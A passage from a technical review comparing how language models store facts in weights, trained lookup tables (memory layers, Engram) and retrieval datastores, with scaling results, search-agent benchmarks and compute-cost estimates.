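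Emadi adds that stored tokens are not interchangeable with training tokens across retrieval methods, because the gain depends on the index, the query and how well the generator uses the retrieved passages. The rates above apply to one retriever and one way of presenting the passages. They are also measured in tokens; Singh and colleagues estimate costs separately.

### Storing text the model has already trained on

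In the main experiment, each token is used either for training or in the datastore, not both. For the larger models, Singh and colleagues also built datastores from text in the generator's training data, and split the gain from retrieving held-out text into two parts. The access benefit is the improvement from retrieving text already used in training, and the novelty premium is the additional improvement when the text is new. For example, if reused text lowers perplexity by 0.40 and held-out text lowers it by 0.50, the access benefit is 0.40 and the novelty premium is 0.10, so reused text provides 80% of the gain from held-out text.

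In the experiments, reuse kept between 72% and 92%. Fang and colleagues' result for their smallest model, 83%, is near the middle of this range, although they measured accuracy on MMLU and the model had twice as many parameters as the largest one here. The premium may be small partly because held-out web pages often repeat facts from other pages. For example, a model can learn from one page that Canberra is the capital of Australia and later retrieve the same fact from another page that counts as new text.

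This weakens Singh and colleagues' suggestion that developers should divide their text between training and the datastore. Developers could instead train on all of the text and also store it. Holding text out of training gains only the novelty premium, which was at most 28% of the benefit of retrieval in these experiments, and the model loses whatever it would have learned from that text. Dividing the text makes more sense when a developer can't afford to train on all of it, or when the text changes after training.

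### Why so much of the gain comes early

One stored token per parameter gives a small model most of its gain from retrieval. This is surprising because, for a billion-parameter model, that is only a billion tokens, a tiny sample of the web and less than a thousandth the size of MassiveDS.

The content of the retrieved passages may explain this. Singh and colleagues read some of them and found that they often matched the subject of a question without containing the answer. For SimpleQA, the retriever returned text on Hegel's views of Romantic art for a question about Hegel, and research on genes and mutations for a biomedical question. Such passages can lower perplexity without supplying the fact, because they can make the right kind of answer more likely, such as the name of an art form or a gene. Even a small datastore can provide passages like these because it has something on most subjects.

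Sometimes the retrieved passages supplied the fact. A model answered "200 years ago" when asked when anyone was last on the moon, but answered 1972 after reading a timeline of the Apollo missions. With retrieval, it also changed its answer for when Australia elected its first prime minister from 1977 to 1901. In other cases, the model replaced one wrong answer with another after reading the passages. On school arithmetic problems, the search mostly returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings, and retrieval made little difference.

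The researchers also tested how much a better search might help by adding the correct answer to the query, which no real system could do. With a datastore of about 20 billion tokens, this improved results on SimpleQA and CommonsenseQA. Larger models gained more, but the gains were modest. Either the datastore lacked many of the answers, or the models could not use them.

If the early gain comes mainly from text on the right subject, the later gain must come from specific facts. The later gain would then grow more slowly, depend more on search quality, and show up more clearly in accuracy than in the perplexity of the answer.

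Several features of the experiment may have limited the later gain. The index compresses each vector of 4,096 numbers to 128 bytes, half of what CompactDS uses for a vector of 768 numbers, and each search covers only 64 of at least 32,768 clusters. The main experiment uses no reranker. Five passages of 900 tokens total 4,500 tokens, but the generators trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, so they may not have been able to use everything the search returned.

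### Beyond 20 stored tokens per parameter

In the formula, the gain keeps growing as the number of stored tokens increases, because a logarithm has no maximum. The ratio R/N does not appear in the formula, so one stored token per parameter is just a convenient point for comparing models of different sizes.

The parameter η should show how large a datastore has to be before it starts to help, but the data do not determine it, because in the fits it rose to the highest value the researchers allowed, 10⁶. At that value, a datastore of a million tokens would give any model half the gain of a billion-token datastore. The smallest datastores in the experiment held about 30 million tokens, so this prediction is untested.

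η reaches its limit because the measurements look more like a sudden jump followed by a slight slope, which the logarithm can match only with an enormous η. With η = 10⁶, the formula predicts that a 1-billion-parameter model gets 82% of the gain from 20 billion stored tokens with only 1 billion, or one token per parameter. The measured median is 91%, which would require an η of about 10¹³.

In the first version of the paper, which used an additive law, Singh and colleagues compared the logarithm with a power law in which the remaining possible gain shrinks as (1 + R/10⁹)^(−γ). Unlike the logarithm, this curve approaches a maximum. The two forms had similar errors, but γ varied from 0.3 on OpenBookQA to 10, its upper limit, on ARC-Challenge and SimpleQA. The table compares the shapes of these curves, with the gain at 20 billion tokens set to 100%.

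| Datastore | Logarithm, η = 10⁶ | Power law, γ = 10 | Power law, γ = 0.305 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 41% | 1% | less than 1% |
| 1 billion tokens | 82% | almost 100% | 31% |
| 20 billion tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 billion tokens | 114% | 100% | 133% |

Depending on the curve, another tenfold increase beyond the tested range would add nothing, one seventh of the gain or one third of it. Similar errors within the range therefore don't show which curve holds outside it.

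MassiveDS has 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 200 per parameter for Llama-2 7B, which is ten times the highest ratio in this experiment. If the logarithm with η = 10⁶ still held at that ratio, one stored token per parameter would give only 75% of the gain from the full datastore, and 20 would give 89%. Shao and colleagues found that perplexity was still falling at the full size, which fits a logarithm better than a curve that levels off early. Accuracy was closer to saturation, since the last tenfold increase in datastore size appeared to add very little.

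The ClueWeb22 results of Ning and colleagues are harder to reconcile with early saturation. If an average page has 1,000 tokens, their smallest datastore already held about 37 tokens per parameter of the 0.6-billion-parameter generator. The generator's F1 score on Natural Questions was 25.4 with that datastore and 35.6 with one 12 times as large. Even if the model had scored zero without retrieval, the smaller datastore would account for only 71% of the gain from the larger one. But the measure is different, and this system reranks its results, which helps it find the best passages in a large collection.

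The evidence for early saturation is therefore limited to the perplexity of answers, for generators of up to 3 billion parameters that read the results of a compressed search through a random sample of web pages. Under those conditions, developers can expect a small datastore to provide most of the benefit. The 91% is a share of the largest gain that Singh and colleagues observed, and a larger datastore or a better search could raise that gain.

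## Storing facts in weights, in trained lookup tables or in text

Singh and colleagues found that a datastore raises the likelihood of the correct answer most in small, briefly trained models, likely in part because these models hold few facts in their weights. A larger model holds more facts and also reads and reasons better. A datastore can replace only the stored facts, so its value depends on how quickly factual knowledge grows with model size. Developers can also make room for more facts by adding a trained lookup table, a large set of parameters of which the model reads only a tiny part for each token.

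### Models learn rare facts last

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's recall of a fact depends on how often the fact appears in the training text. For each question in TriviaQA and Natural Questions, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had ten such documents and more than 55% of those that had 10,000.

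To check that the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, leaving out the documents relevant to a sample of questions the second time. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It changed little on questions that had few, because the first model could rarely answer those either.

Larger models do better on rare facts, but accuracy improves slowly with size. On Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose linearly with the logarithm of their size. Extrapolating this trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy, though their introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example. Even the lower figure is more than 5,000 times the size of the largest BLOOM model, so the extrapolation shows that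 reaching human accuracy through scaling alone is impractical, but it can't reliably predict how many parameters that would take.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) were more pessimistic about scale in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, because they found that almost all the benefit of size came from popular subjects. They wrote PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about subjects of widely varying popularity, measured by monthly Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%.

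A formula from Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, suggests why rare facts might seem not to benefit. They asked models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and scored each reference from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48·log₁₀P + 0.46·log₁₀S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The formula gives these predictions:

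| Parameters | Topic with 100 works | Topic with 1 million works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.40 | 0.81 |

The common topic gains more than twice as much as the rare one when the model grows from 8 to 70 billion parameters, and about as much as the rare one when it grows from 70 to 405 billion. For rare facts, most of the models in the PopQA experiment may have been on the flat lower part of the curve, where a larger model makes little difference.

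According to the formula, a model needs about twice as many parameters to do equally well on a topic with a tenth of the literature. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million scholarly works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic, although their rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are rough, because the formula explains only 60% of the variation in scores. The number of scholarly works is also an indirect measure of how often a topic appears in the training text, which most developers do not publish.

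### How many bits a parameter can hold

A model might fail to recall rare facts because it lacks the capacity to store them or because they appeared too few times in its training data. To separate these causes, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies, whose information content they could calculate. A birth date chosen at random from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years contains log₂(12 × 28 × 200), or about 16 bits. Adding a birth city, university, subject of study, employer and pronoun brings the total to about 48 bits per person, not counting the name.

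Models trained on each fact 1,000 times, in varying words, stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could hold the biographies of about 40 million people. Models trained on each fact 100 times stored 1 bit per parameter. After further training, the models could answer questions about the facts, so they had not just memorized sentences.

By this estimate, a 7-billion-parameter model can store 14 billion bits, more than Allen-Zhu and Li think English Wikipedia and textbooks contain combined. Models of this size still fail on many facts from Wikipedia, so capacity can't be the only problem. Most facts don't appear 1,000 times in the training text, and unimportant text takes up some of the model's capacity. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Adding a marker to the useful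 text, much like a trusted website's name, reduced this loss to a factor of two. A text datastore avoids this problem because it needs only one copy of a fact, provided the retriever finds it.

The figure of 2 bits per parameter is not universal. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how many bits the trained models saved in encoding their training data. They found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter in a similar experiment with random labels. These experiments measure how much arbitrary data a model can store, but a model that can reproduce a string may still be unable to use a fact from it to answer a question.

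### Newer models of the same size know little more

Better training has greatly reduced the number of parameters a model needs for many tasks. One estimate, the Densing Law, is that the size needed for a given capability halves every three and a half months. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested whether this also holds for factual knowledge, using about 1,300 questions that range from well-known facts to the research fields of obscure computer scientists.

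Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, every tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models scored little better than older ones of the same size. The score at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, whereas the Densing Law predicts 1.29 points a month.

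Facts therefore don't follow the Densing Law, but slower progress is possible. At the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.33 points a month, the number of parameters needed for a given score would still fall by almost half each year. The relationship between score and size may look more regular than it is, because Li dropped candidate questions that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong. Newer models that decline to answer more often also score lower on this test, regardless of what they know.

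The test measures recall, which reasoning can improve without adding facts. Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised scores by an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models, and by 17.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that leading models store many facts they can't readily recall.

### What retrieval can and cannot replace

A model's ability to use a fact it has just read depends less on size than its ability to recall one. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) compares models on both tasks. Large models scored about twice as high as small ones when they had to recall facts, but scores stopped improving above a certain size when the prompt supplied the facts.

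If a passage supplies the fact, its rarity also no longer lowers accuracy. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, whereas without retrieval it was lowest on those questions. People were also most accurate on them, perhaps because questions about obscure subjects tend to be simpler. When keyword search supplied the passages instead, accuracy again improved most on rare facts.

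Real retrieval can also make answers worse. On PopQA, GPT-3 got 17% of all questions right only when given the top passage from Contriever, but it got another 10% right only without it. The passage contained the answer for 88% of the first group and only 14% of the second. The second group was mainly about popular subjects, which GPT-3 already knew.

Mallen and colleagues therefore retrieved passages only for subjects below a certain popularity. Their best system used this rule to choose between a retrieved passage and one that GPT-3 wrote. It scored 46.5%, 5.3 points more than any system that treated all questions alike. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less from the rule, because retrieval worked better for them on almost every question.

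If newer small models get better at reasoning without storing many more facts, they should also get better at using retrieved text, and retrieval would remain useful.

### Memory layers

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a large number of small networks, called experts, and only a few of them process each token. In Li's tests, the total number of parameters in these models predicted factual recall better than the number active for each token (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). This suggests that models can store facts in parameters they rarely use.

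A memory layer replaces one of the network's ordinary layers with a table of keys and values that the model learns in training. The layer turns the current token's internal vector into a query, finds the k keys that have the highest dot products with the query, and returns a weighted average of their values. This resembles the search in a kNN-LM, but the stored vectors are trained parameters rather than records of particular pieces of text.

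Comparing the query with millions of keys would be slow. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (Lample et al., 2019) avoids this by building each key from two halves, so 1,024 first halves and 1,024 second halves give about a million keys. The layer splits the query in two, finds the best k halves on each side, and then compares only the k² combinations of those. The search still finds the exact best matches, and its first step takes only 2,048 comparisons of half-length vectors.

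Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, expanded such tables to 64 million keys, with 128 billion parameters. Three layers of the model shared one table. With about a million keys, memory layers clearly beat a mixture-of-experts model of similar size on factual questions:

| Model based on a 373-million-parameter network | Total parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA (F1) |
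|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.37 billion | 2.6 | 17.7 |
| Mixture of experts | 1.83 billion | 4.0 | 19.9 |
| Memory layers | 1.43 billion | 5.8 | 28.1 |

A 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on factual questions kept rising as its lookup table grew. With the largest table, it approached the accuracy of Llama 7B, which was trained with ten times as much compute. That table added 128 billion parameters, about 22 times the difference in size between the two ordinary models. A table parameter therefore improves accuracy much less than an ordinary one, but it adds almost no computation.

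Memory layers may also help a model learn facts from fewer examples. Berges and colleagues added a 64-billion-parameter table to an 8-billion-parameter model and found that it helped more after 200 billion training tokens than after a trillion. After a trillion tokens, the model with the table approached the performance of Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion.

### Engram: a table indexed by the last few tokens

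In January 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University presented Engram, a simpler kind of trained table. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary models waste computation recognising familiar phrases. In one earlier experiment, a model took six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one particular person. A table could recognise such a phrase in one step.

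Engram works as follows:

1. It replaces tokens that differ only in details such as capitalization or a leading space with a single form.
2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, and applies eight hash functions to each group. A hash function turns a sequence of tokens into a row number, always giving the same number for the same sequence.
3. It fetches the 16 vectors in those rows, which the model learned in training, and joins them together.
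4. It compares the result with the model's current internal state and calculates a gate, a number between 0 and 1.
5. It multiplies the fetched information by the gate, processes it briefly together with that of neighbouring tokens, and adds it to the internal state.

There are far more possible phrases than rows, so unrelated phrases sometimes share a row. Using eight hash functions helps because two phrases that collide under one function will probably not collide under the others. The gate handles the remaining errors and phrases with several meanings. It is

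α = σ(h·k/√d)

where h is the internal state, k is a vector calculated from the fetched information, d is their length, and both vectors are first rescaled to a standard size. If the fetched information doesn't fit the context, h·k is low and the gate is nearly closed. In tests, it opened widely at the end of phrases such as "Alexander the Great".

Engram looks up only the last two or three tokens, so it can't search for a passage that answers a question the way a retriever can. It can supply what the model has learned about a name, but the rest of the network has to compute the answer.

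Cheng and colleagues first asked how to divide a fixed number of parameters between experts and the table. They kept the computation per token constant and varied only the split of the parameters that are inactive for a given token. For models with about 10 billion total parameters, the loss was 1.7248 with no table and 1.7109 with about 20% of the inactive parameters in the table. The benefit disappeared at about 60%, and beyond that the model did worse than with experts alone, since the table can't do the experts' processing. The best share was similar, 20% to 25%, in models a little over half the size.

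The improvement of 0.0139 is small, equivalent to 1.4% lower perplexity. In a second experiment, the researchers enlarged the table without removing any experts. They increased the number of slots from 2.58×10⁵ to 10⁷ in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, adding as many as 13 billion parameters. The loss fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of slots, with no sign of levelling off over this 39-fold range.

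They then trained larger models on 262 billion tokens. In the table below, the second model has the same total size as the first but replaces some of the experts with a lookup table. The third has the same experts as the second and a larger lookup table. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Measure | Experts only | 5.7-billion-parameter table | 18.5-billion-parameter table |
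|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | 1.634 | 1.622 | 1.610 |
| MMLU | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MATH | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

Surprisingly, the first table improved reasoning more than factual recall, probably because it does phrase recognition that the early layers would otherwise do, leaving more of the network for other work. The internal state at layer 5 of the model with the table most resembled the state at about layer 12 of the model without it. Accuracy on PopQA, which contains many rare facts, barely improved until the table was enlarged. The larger table lowered the loss further but had mixed effects on accuracy, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to insufficient training.

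The table still holds much of the model's factual knowledge. With the table's output switched off, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. This test probably exaggerates the table's role, because the model had never trained without it. Still, the difference supports the view that factual recall and reading comprehension rely on different parts of a model.

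### Pretraining a model to look facts up

Both kinds of table store facts in trained numbers that people can't read. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) instead taught models to leave specific facts to a readable database. They used a language model to mark facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and collected 54.6 million facts as entries such as "Napoleon, birth date: August 15, 1769".

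The training text contains a database query before each marked fact. The model learns to write the query, but the training loss excludes the answer, so training does little to make the model memorize it. When the trained model writes a query, the system finds the closest database entry and inserts its value into the text, and the model continues from there.

The database made short biographies more accurate. On FactScore, which measures the percentage of statements that a trusted source supports, a 382-million-parameter model scored 14.0 with ordinary training and 31.9 with the database, close to the 34.0 of Llama-2 7B. General language understanding did not get worse. However, these models were trained only on Wikipedia, which suits a test of biographies, and the largest had fewer than 400 million parameters.

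Zhao and colleagues also compared the method with ordinary retrieval of four Wikipedia articles, using models with 355 million parameters. The database did better on biographies (23.9 against 20.1), but retrieval did much better on completing single facts (75.8% against 58.7%). The retrieval system's baseline scores match those of OpenAI's original GPT-2, which was trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the type of memory. A text datastore can also hold explanations and long arguments, which don't fit in a database of short entries.

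### Three kinds of memory compared

Trained tables have some of the advantages of a datastore, but a developer can't edit them like text.

| | Ordinary weights | Trained lookup table | Text datastore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a fact | Repeated training | Repeated training, perhaps with fewer examples | One pass through a small encoder |
| Reading a fact | Computation with all active weights | A few table rows per token | A search and a longer prompt |
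| Correcting a fact | More training, which may affect other facts | More training; unrelated phrases can share a row in Engram | Replacing or deleting passages |
| Observed scaling | Recall rises roughly with the logarithm of size | Loss falls steadily up to 10 million slots in Engram; recall rises up to 128 billion table parameters in memory layers | Perplexity falls up to 1.4 trillion tokens; accuracy often flattens earlier |

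Adding a fact to a text index takes far less computation than training a model on it. Suppose a fact takes 20 tokens to state. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on one mention takes about 6 × 7 billion × 20 = 8.4×10¹¹ operations, or 8.4×10¹⁴ for 1,000 mentions. Indexing one mention with Contriever takes about 2 × 177 million × 20 = 7×10⁹ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the number needed to train on 1,000 mentions. Much of the training would be necessary anyway, because the same text also teaches the model language and reasoning.

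Reading from a trained table slows a model only slightly. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* that Engram fetches only about 5 kilobytes per token for each layer that uses the table. The tokens alone determine which rows the system needs, so it can fetch them from ordinary computer memory while the graphics processor works on earlier layers. Cheng and colleagues found that a 100-billion-parameter table stored this way reduced the number of tokens processed per second by less than 3%. In simulations with different software and hardware, Ma and colleagues measured reductions of 7% to 8%, and slightly larger ones when several servers could share one table.

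Facts stored as text are clearly easier to edit. Zhao and colleagues could make their model forget selected facts by deleting database entries, without further training or harm to its other abilities. This works only if the fact is not also in the weights. An ordinary generator may have an outdated fact in its weights and can still repeat it if the search fails, even after a developer corrects the datastore.

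None of these experiments tests a trained table and a text datastore on the same generator. The two could complement each other, because Engram mainly helps with common phrases and reasoning, while retrieval helps most with rare facts. But a table that improves recall would leave fewer errors for retrieval to correct, so the separate gains may not add up.

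## Compute at question time and the total cost

A text datastore takes little compute to build and is easy to edit, but the generator has to process retrieved passages again for every question. Each answer takes more compute when developers add more passages, other prompt text or rounds of search, so a small generator with a datastore can use more compute in total than a larger one without.

### Longer prompts or more searches

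Yue, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling for Long-Context Retrieval Augmented Generation*, measured how accuracy grows with the amount of text a model reads per question. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024 that accepts up to a million tokens at once, and four sets of questions that require several facts, including HotpotQA. They measured compute by effective context length, which counts every token the model reads before its final answer, so running the model five times on 20,000 tokens each time counts as 100,000 tokens.

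They compared three strategies. Ordinary retrieval puts up to 1,000 documents before the question. Demonstration-based retrieval adds up to 256 worked examples, each with its own documents, question and answer. Iterative retrieval also splits the question into simpler ones. In each of up to five rounds, the model writes a sub-question, the system retrieves documents for it, and the model answers it. For each token limit, they tried many combinations of these settings and kept the best. With no documents or examples, exact match averaged 18.2% over the four sets.

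| Token limit | Ordinary | With demonstrations | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 35.7 | 37.3 | 30.9 |
| 32,000 | 37.1 | 39.2 | 35.4 |
| 128,000 | 38.5 | 40.8 | 46.9 |
| 1 million | – | 41.9 | 50.5 |
| 5 million | – | – | 51.7 |

Yue and colleagues conclude that performance rises almost linearly with the order of magnitude of compute, up to about a million tokens. The average scores fit a straight line only loosely. The best score rises by 7.7 points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, by 3.6 between 128,000 and about 1 million, and by 1.2 between 1 million and about 5 million. Much of the improvement comes from switching to iterative retrieval once the token limit allows several rounds. The best score also can't fall as the limit rises, because a system can use fewer tokens than the limit allows. Accuracy did eventually fall when the system read more documents. It peaked at between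 100 and 500, even though the search found nearly everything the questions required when it returned about 1,000.

The researchers also fitted a formula for choosing the number of documents k, examples m and rounds n:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = (a₁ + b₁·i_doc)·ln k + (a₂ + b₂·i_ex)·ln m + a₃·ln n + c

P is the score as a fraction, and the left side is its log-odds. The value i_doc is the improvement on that set of questions from adding a single document, and i_ex is the improvement from adding a single example. The other constants depend on the model. If the coefficient of ln k is 0.1, going from one document to 100 adds 0.46 to the log-odds, which raises a score of 50% to 61% but a score of 90% only to 93%.

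The formula explained about 90% of the variation in scores. When the researchers fitted it to three of the sets and used it to choose settings for the fourth, those settings reached 96.6% of the best score they had found. Predictions beyond the fitted range were less accurate. They differed from the actual scores by an average of 2.8% when going from 128,000 to one million tokens, and 5.6% from one million to five million.

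Yue and colleagues did not count the compute used to search or to write the answer, which was usually shorter than ten tokens. Leaving out the compute for writing would matter more for a model that reasons at length before answering.

### Fitted curves for the rest of the pipeline

Zhou, Ao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Scaling Law for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, fitted separate curves to four quantities. Their generators were T5 and OPT, much older models with at most 30 billion parameters. They retrieved text from Wikipedia and measured F1 on Natural Questions, TriviaQA, WebQuestions and FEVER, a set of claims to check. The constants in the table differ from row to row.

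| Quantity | Fitted formula | Range | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever parameters, S | A·(1 − S^(−α)) + δ | 110 million to 4.8 billion | 0.996–0.999 |
| Generator parameters, S | C − B·S^(−α) | 1.3 to 30 billion | 0.997–0.999 |
| Retrieved documents, n | A/(1 + e^(−α(n − B))) + δ | 1 to 100 | 0.939–0.977 |
| Context length, w | A·e^(−βw)/(1 + e^(−α(w − B))) + δ | up to 2,048 tokens | 0.935–0.960 |

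The curves for model size are power laws that flatten towards a maximum. The curve for documents is S-shaped, and the curve for context length adds a slow decay because a long context can contain distracting text. On Natural Questions, the generator formula gives an F1 of 0.239 at 1.3 billion parameters and 0.269 at 30 billion, so a 23-fold increase in size adds only three points.

The high R² values are weak evidence for these particular formulas, because each size curve has three constants fitted to only four retrievers or five generators. The constants printed for the number of documents can't be right. On TriviaQA they give an F1 of 1.05 at 100 documents, but the maximum is 1 and the plotted scores stay below about 0.5. That experiment limited the context to 512 tokens, which leaves about five tokens for each of 100 documents, and the paper doesn't explain how the generator read them.

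Zhou and colleagues then combined all four quantities in one formula:

F1 = A/(1 + e^(−z)) + δ

z = α_r·ln S_r + α_g·ln S_g + (S-shaped terms for documents and context) − B

They report an R² between 0.938 and 0.975, but warn that the fit may not always be reliable. With the constants printed for Natural Questions, the predicted F1 stays between 0.20 and 0.21 for every model size they tested, which contradicts their separate curves. They advise choosing a mid-sized retriever and, when time is limited, giving it to the generator before the retriever. This advice relies on these fits and on a simplified model of response times. The finding of diminishing returns in every direction is more credible than the numbers.

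Returns can also turn negative. In *Scaling Laws for Compound AI Systems*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, Johari (2026) gave rerankers increasingly large pools of candidate passages. MiniLM-L6, a small cross-encoder, kept improving, but MonoT5 got worse with large pools. Johari also had a language model rewrite each question in several ways and merged the search results. This helped vector search much more than keyword search, because the rewritten questions led vector search to different parts of the collection. The merging step ranked some of the relevant passages too low, so the recall of the merged top 50 was still 15% to 17% below that of an ideal merge. The gains in retrieval carried over only partly to answer quality.

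### Search agents on a fixed collection

A search agent is a language model that writes its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. When agents search the live web, researchers can't easily separate the model's contribution from the search engine's. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) solves this with a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents and 830 questions about facts that are hard to find. Human annotators verified the documents needed for each question, about six on average, and the researchers added misleading documents from web searches. Each search returns the first 512 tokens of each of five documents.

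In the table, vector search uses Qwen3-Embedding-8B. In the last column, the model receives all the verified documents and doesn't have to search.

| Model | Keyword search | Vector search | Searches per question (vector) | All evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 8.7 | 93.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 10.2 | – |
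| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 24.0 | – |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 21.7 | – |

In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), finding the documents was much harder than reading them. GPT-4.1 led Qwen3-32B by 25 points when both used vector search, but by only 10 when both were given the evidence. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had perfect scores on single-fact questions at every length from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, although the scores move in steps that suggest only 16 questions were asked at each length.

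The retriever made a large difference, but so did the model's use of it, since o3 with keyword search beat GPT-4.1 with vector search. A single vector search with the full question as the query found 47.7% of the evidence documents in its top 100 results. GPT-5 found 79.0% using 22 searches that returned at most about 109 results in total. With keyword search, the single query found 4.7% and GPT-5 found 61.7%. For questions like these, writing new queries based on earlier results is much more effective than reading further down one list.

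More searching can partly make up for a smaller model. When Chen and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, from low to high, its searches per question rose from 1.9 to 23.9 and its accuracy from 13.4% to 34.6%. The six times larger gpt-oss-120B scored 24.9% at low effort, with 2.2 searches per question, and 42.9% at high effort. Letting GPT-4.1 open full documents, instead of reading only the first 512 tokens of each, also raised its accuracy from 35.4% to 43.6%.

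Chen and colleagues also added 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, which gave the collection almost 100 times as many documents. With vector search, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. With keyword search, it rose from 3.5% to 5.4%, perhaps because a larger collection gives a better estimate of which words are rare. The original collection already contained the evidence, so the experiment measures the effect of distracting documents, not the benefit of new facts. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may search better.

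Developers can also train a model to search. *CAFE* (2026) reports results on the same benchmark for a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Exact match rose from 4.4% to 5.3% after training on example searches, and to 6.8% with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries questions and learns from the outcomes. The paper's own method, which also trains the feedback the model receives, reached 7.7%. All three methods helped, but the gains were small compared with the 21 points GPT-4.1 gained from a better retriever. Chen and colleagues found that Search-R1-32B, a model trained to search, did no better with vector search than the general-purpose Qwen3-32B. Both models searched fewer than two times per question.

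An agent still needs a good search tool. In their experiment with the documents of a fictional company, Wang and colleagues also tested an agent that had no index and explored the files with commands for listing, searching and reading. With the smallest collection, it scored 77.4, slightly more than a single keyword search, but it used 226,000 tokens per question, compared with 5,800 for keyword search. Keyword search overtook it when the collection reached about 10 million tokens. At the full size of 601 million tokens, the agent scored 30.7, almost 20 points less than keyword search. The agent had a limit of 80 model calls, which it reached on 31% of the questions at full size, but its accuracy also fell on questions where it stayed within the limit.

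### What a datastore costs to build

To build a vector index, an encoder with N_e parameters processes each of the R stored tokens once, which takes about 2·N_e·R operations. Indexing the 1.44 trillion tokens in MassiveDS with a 177-million-parameter encoder therefore takes about 5.1×10²⁰ operations. Training a generator with N parameters on D tokens takes 6·N·D operations. For 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, this is 8.4×10²², about 165 times as many as building the index.

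The ratio of the two costs is

2·N_e·R / (6·N·D) = ⅓ · (N_e/N) · (R/D)

so the datastore becomes expensive when the encoder is large compared with the generator. Singh and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter encoder for all their generators and calculated the following costs for the largest datastore and longest training run at each size.

| Generator | Training tokens | Stored tokens | Indexing cost / training cost |
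|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 4.5 billion | 0.6 billion | 11.85 |
| 136 million | 20.4 billion | 2.7 billion | 2.61 |
| 233 million | 35 billion | 4.7 billion | 1.53 |
| 728 million | 72.8 billion | 14.6 billion | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 20 billion | 0.53 |
| 3 billion | 75 billion | 20 billion | 0.24 |

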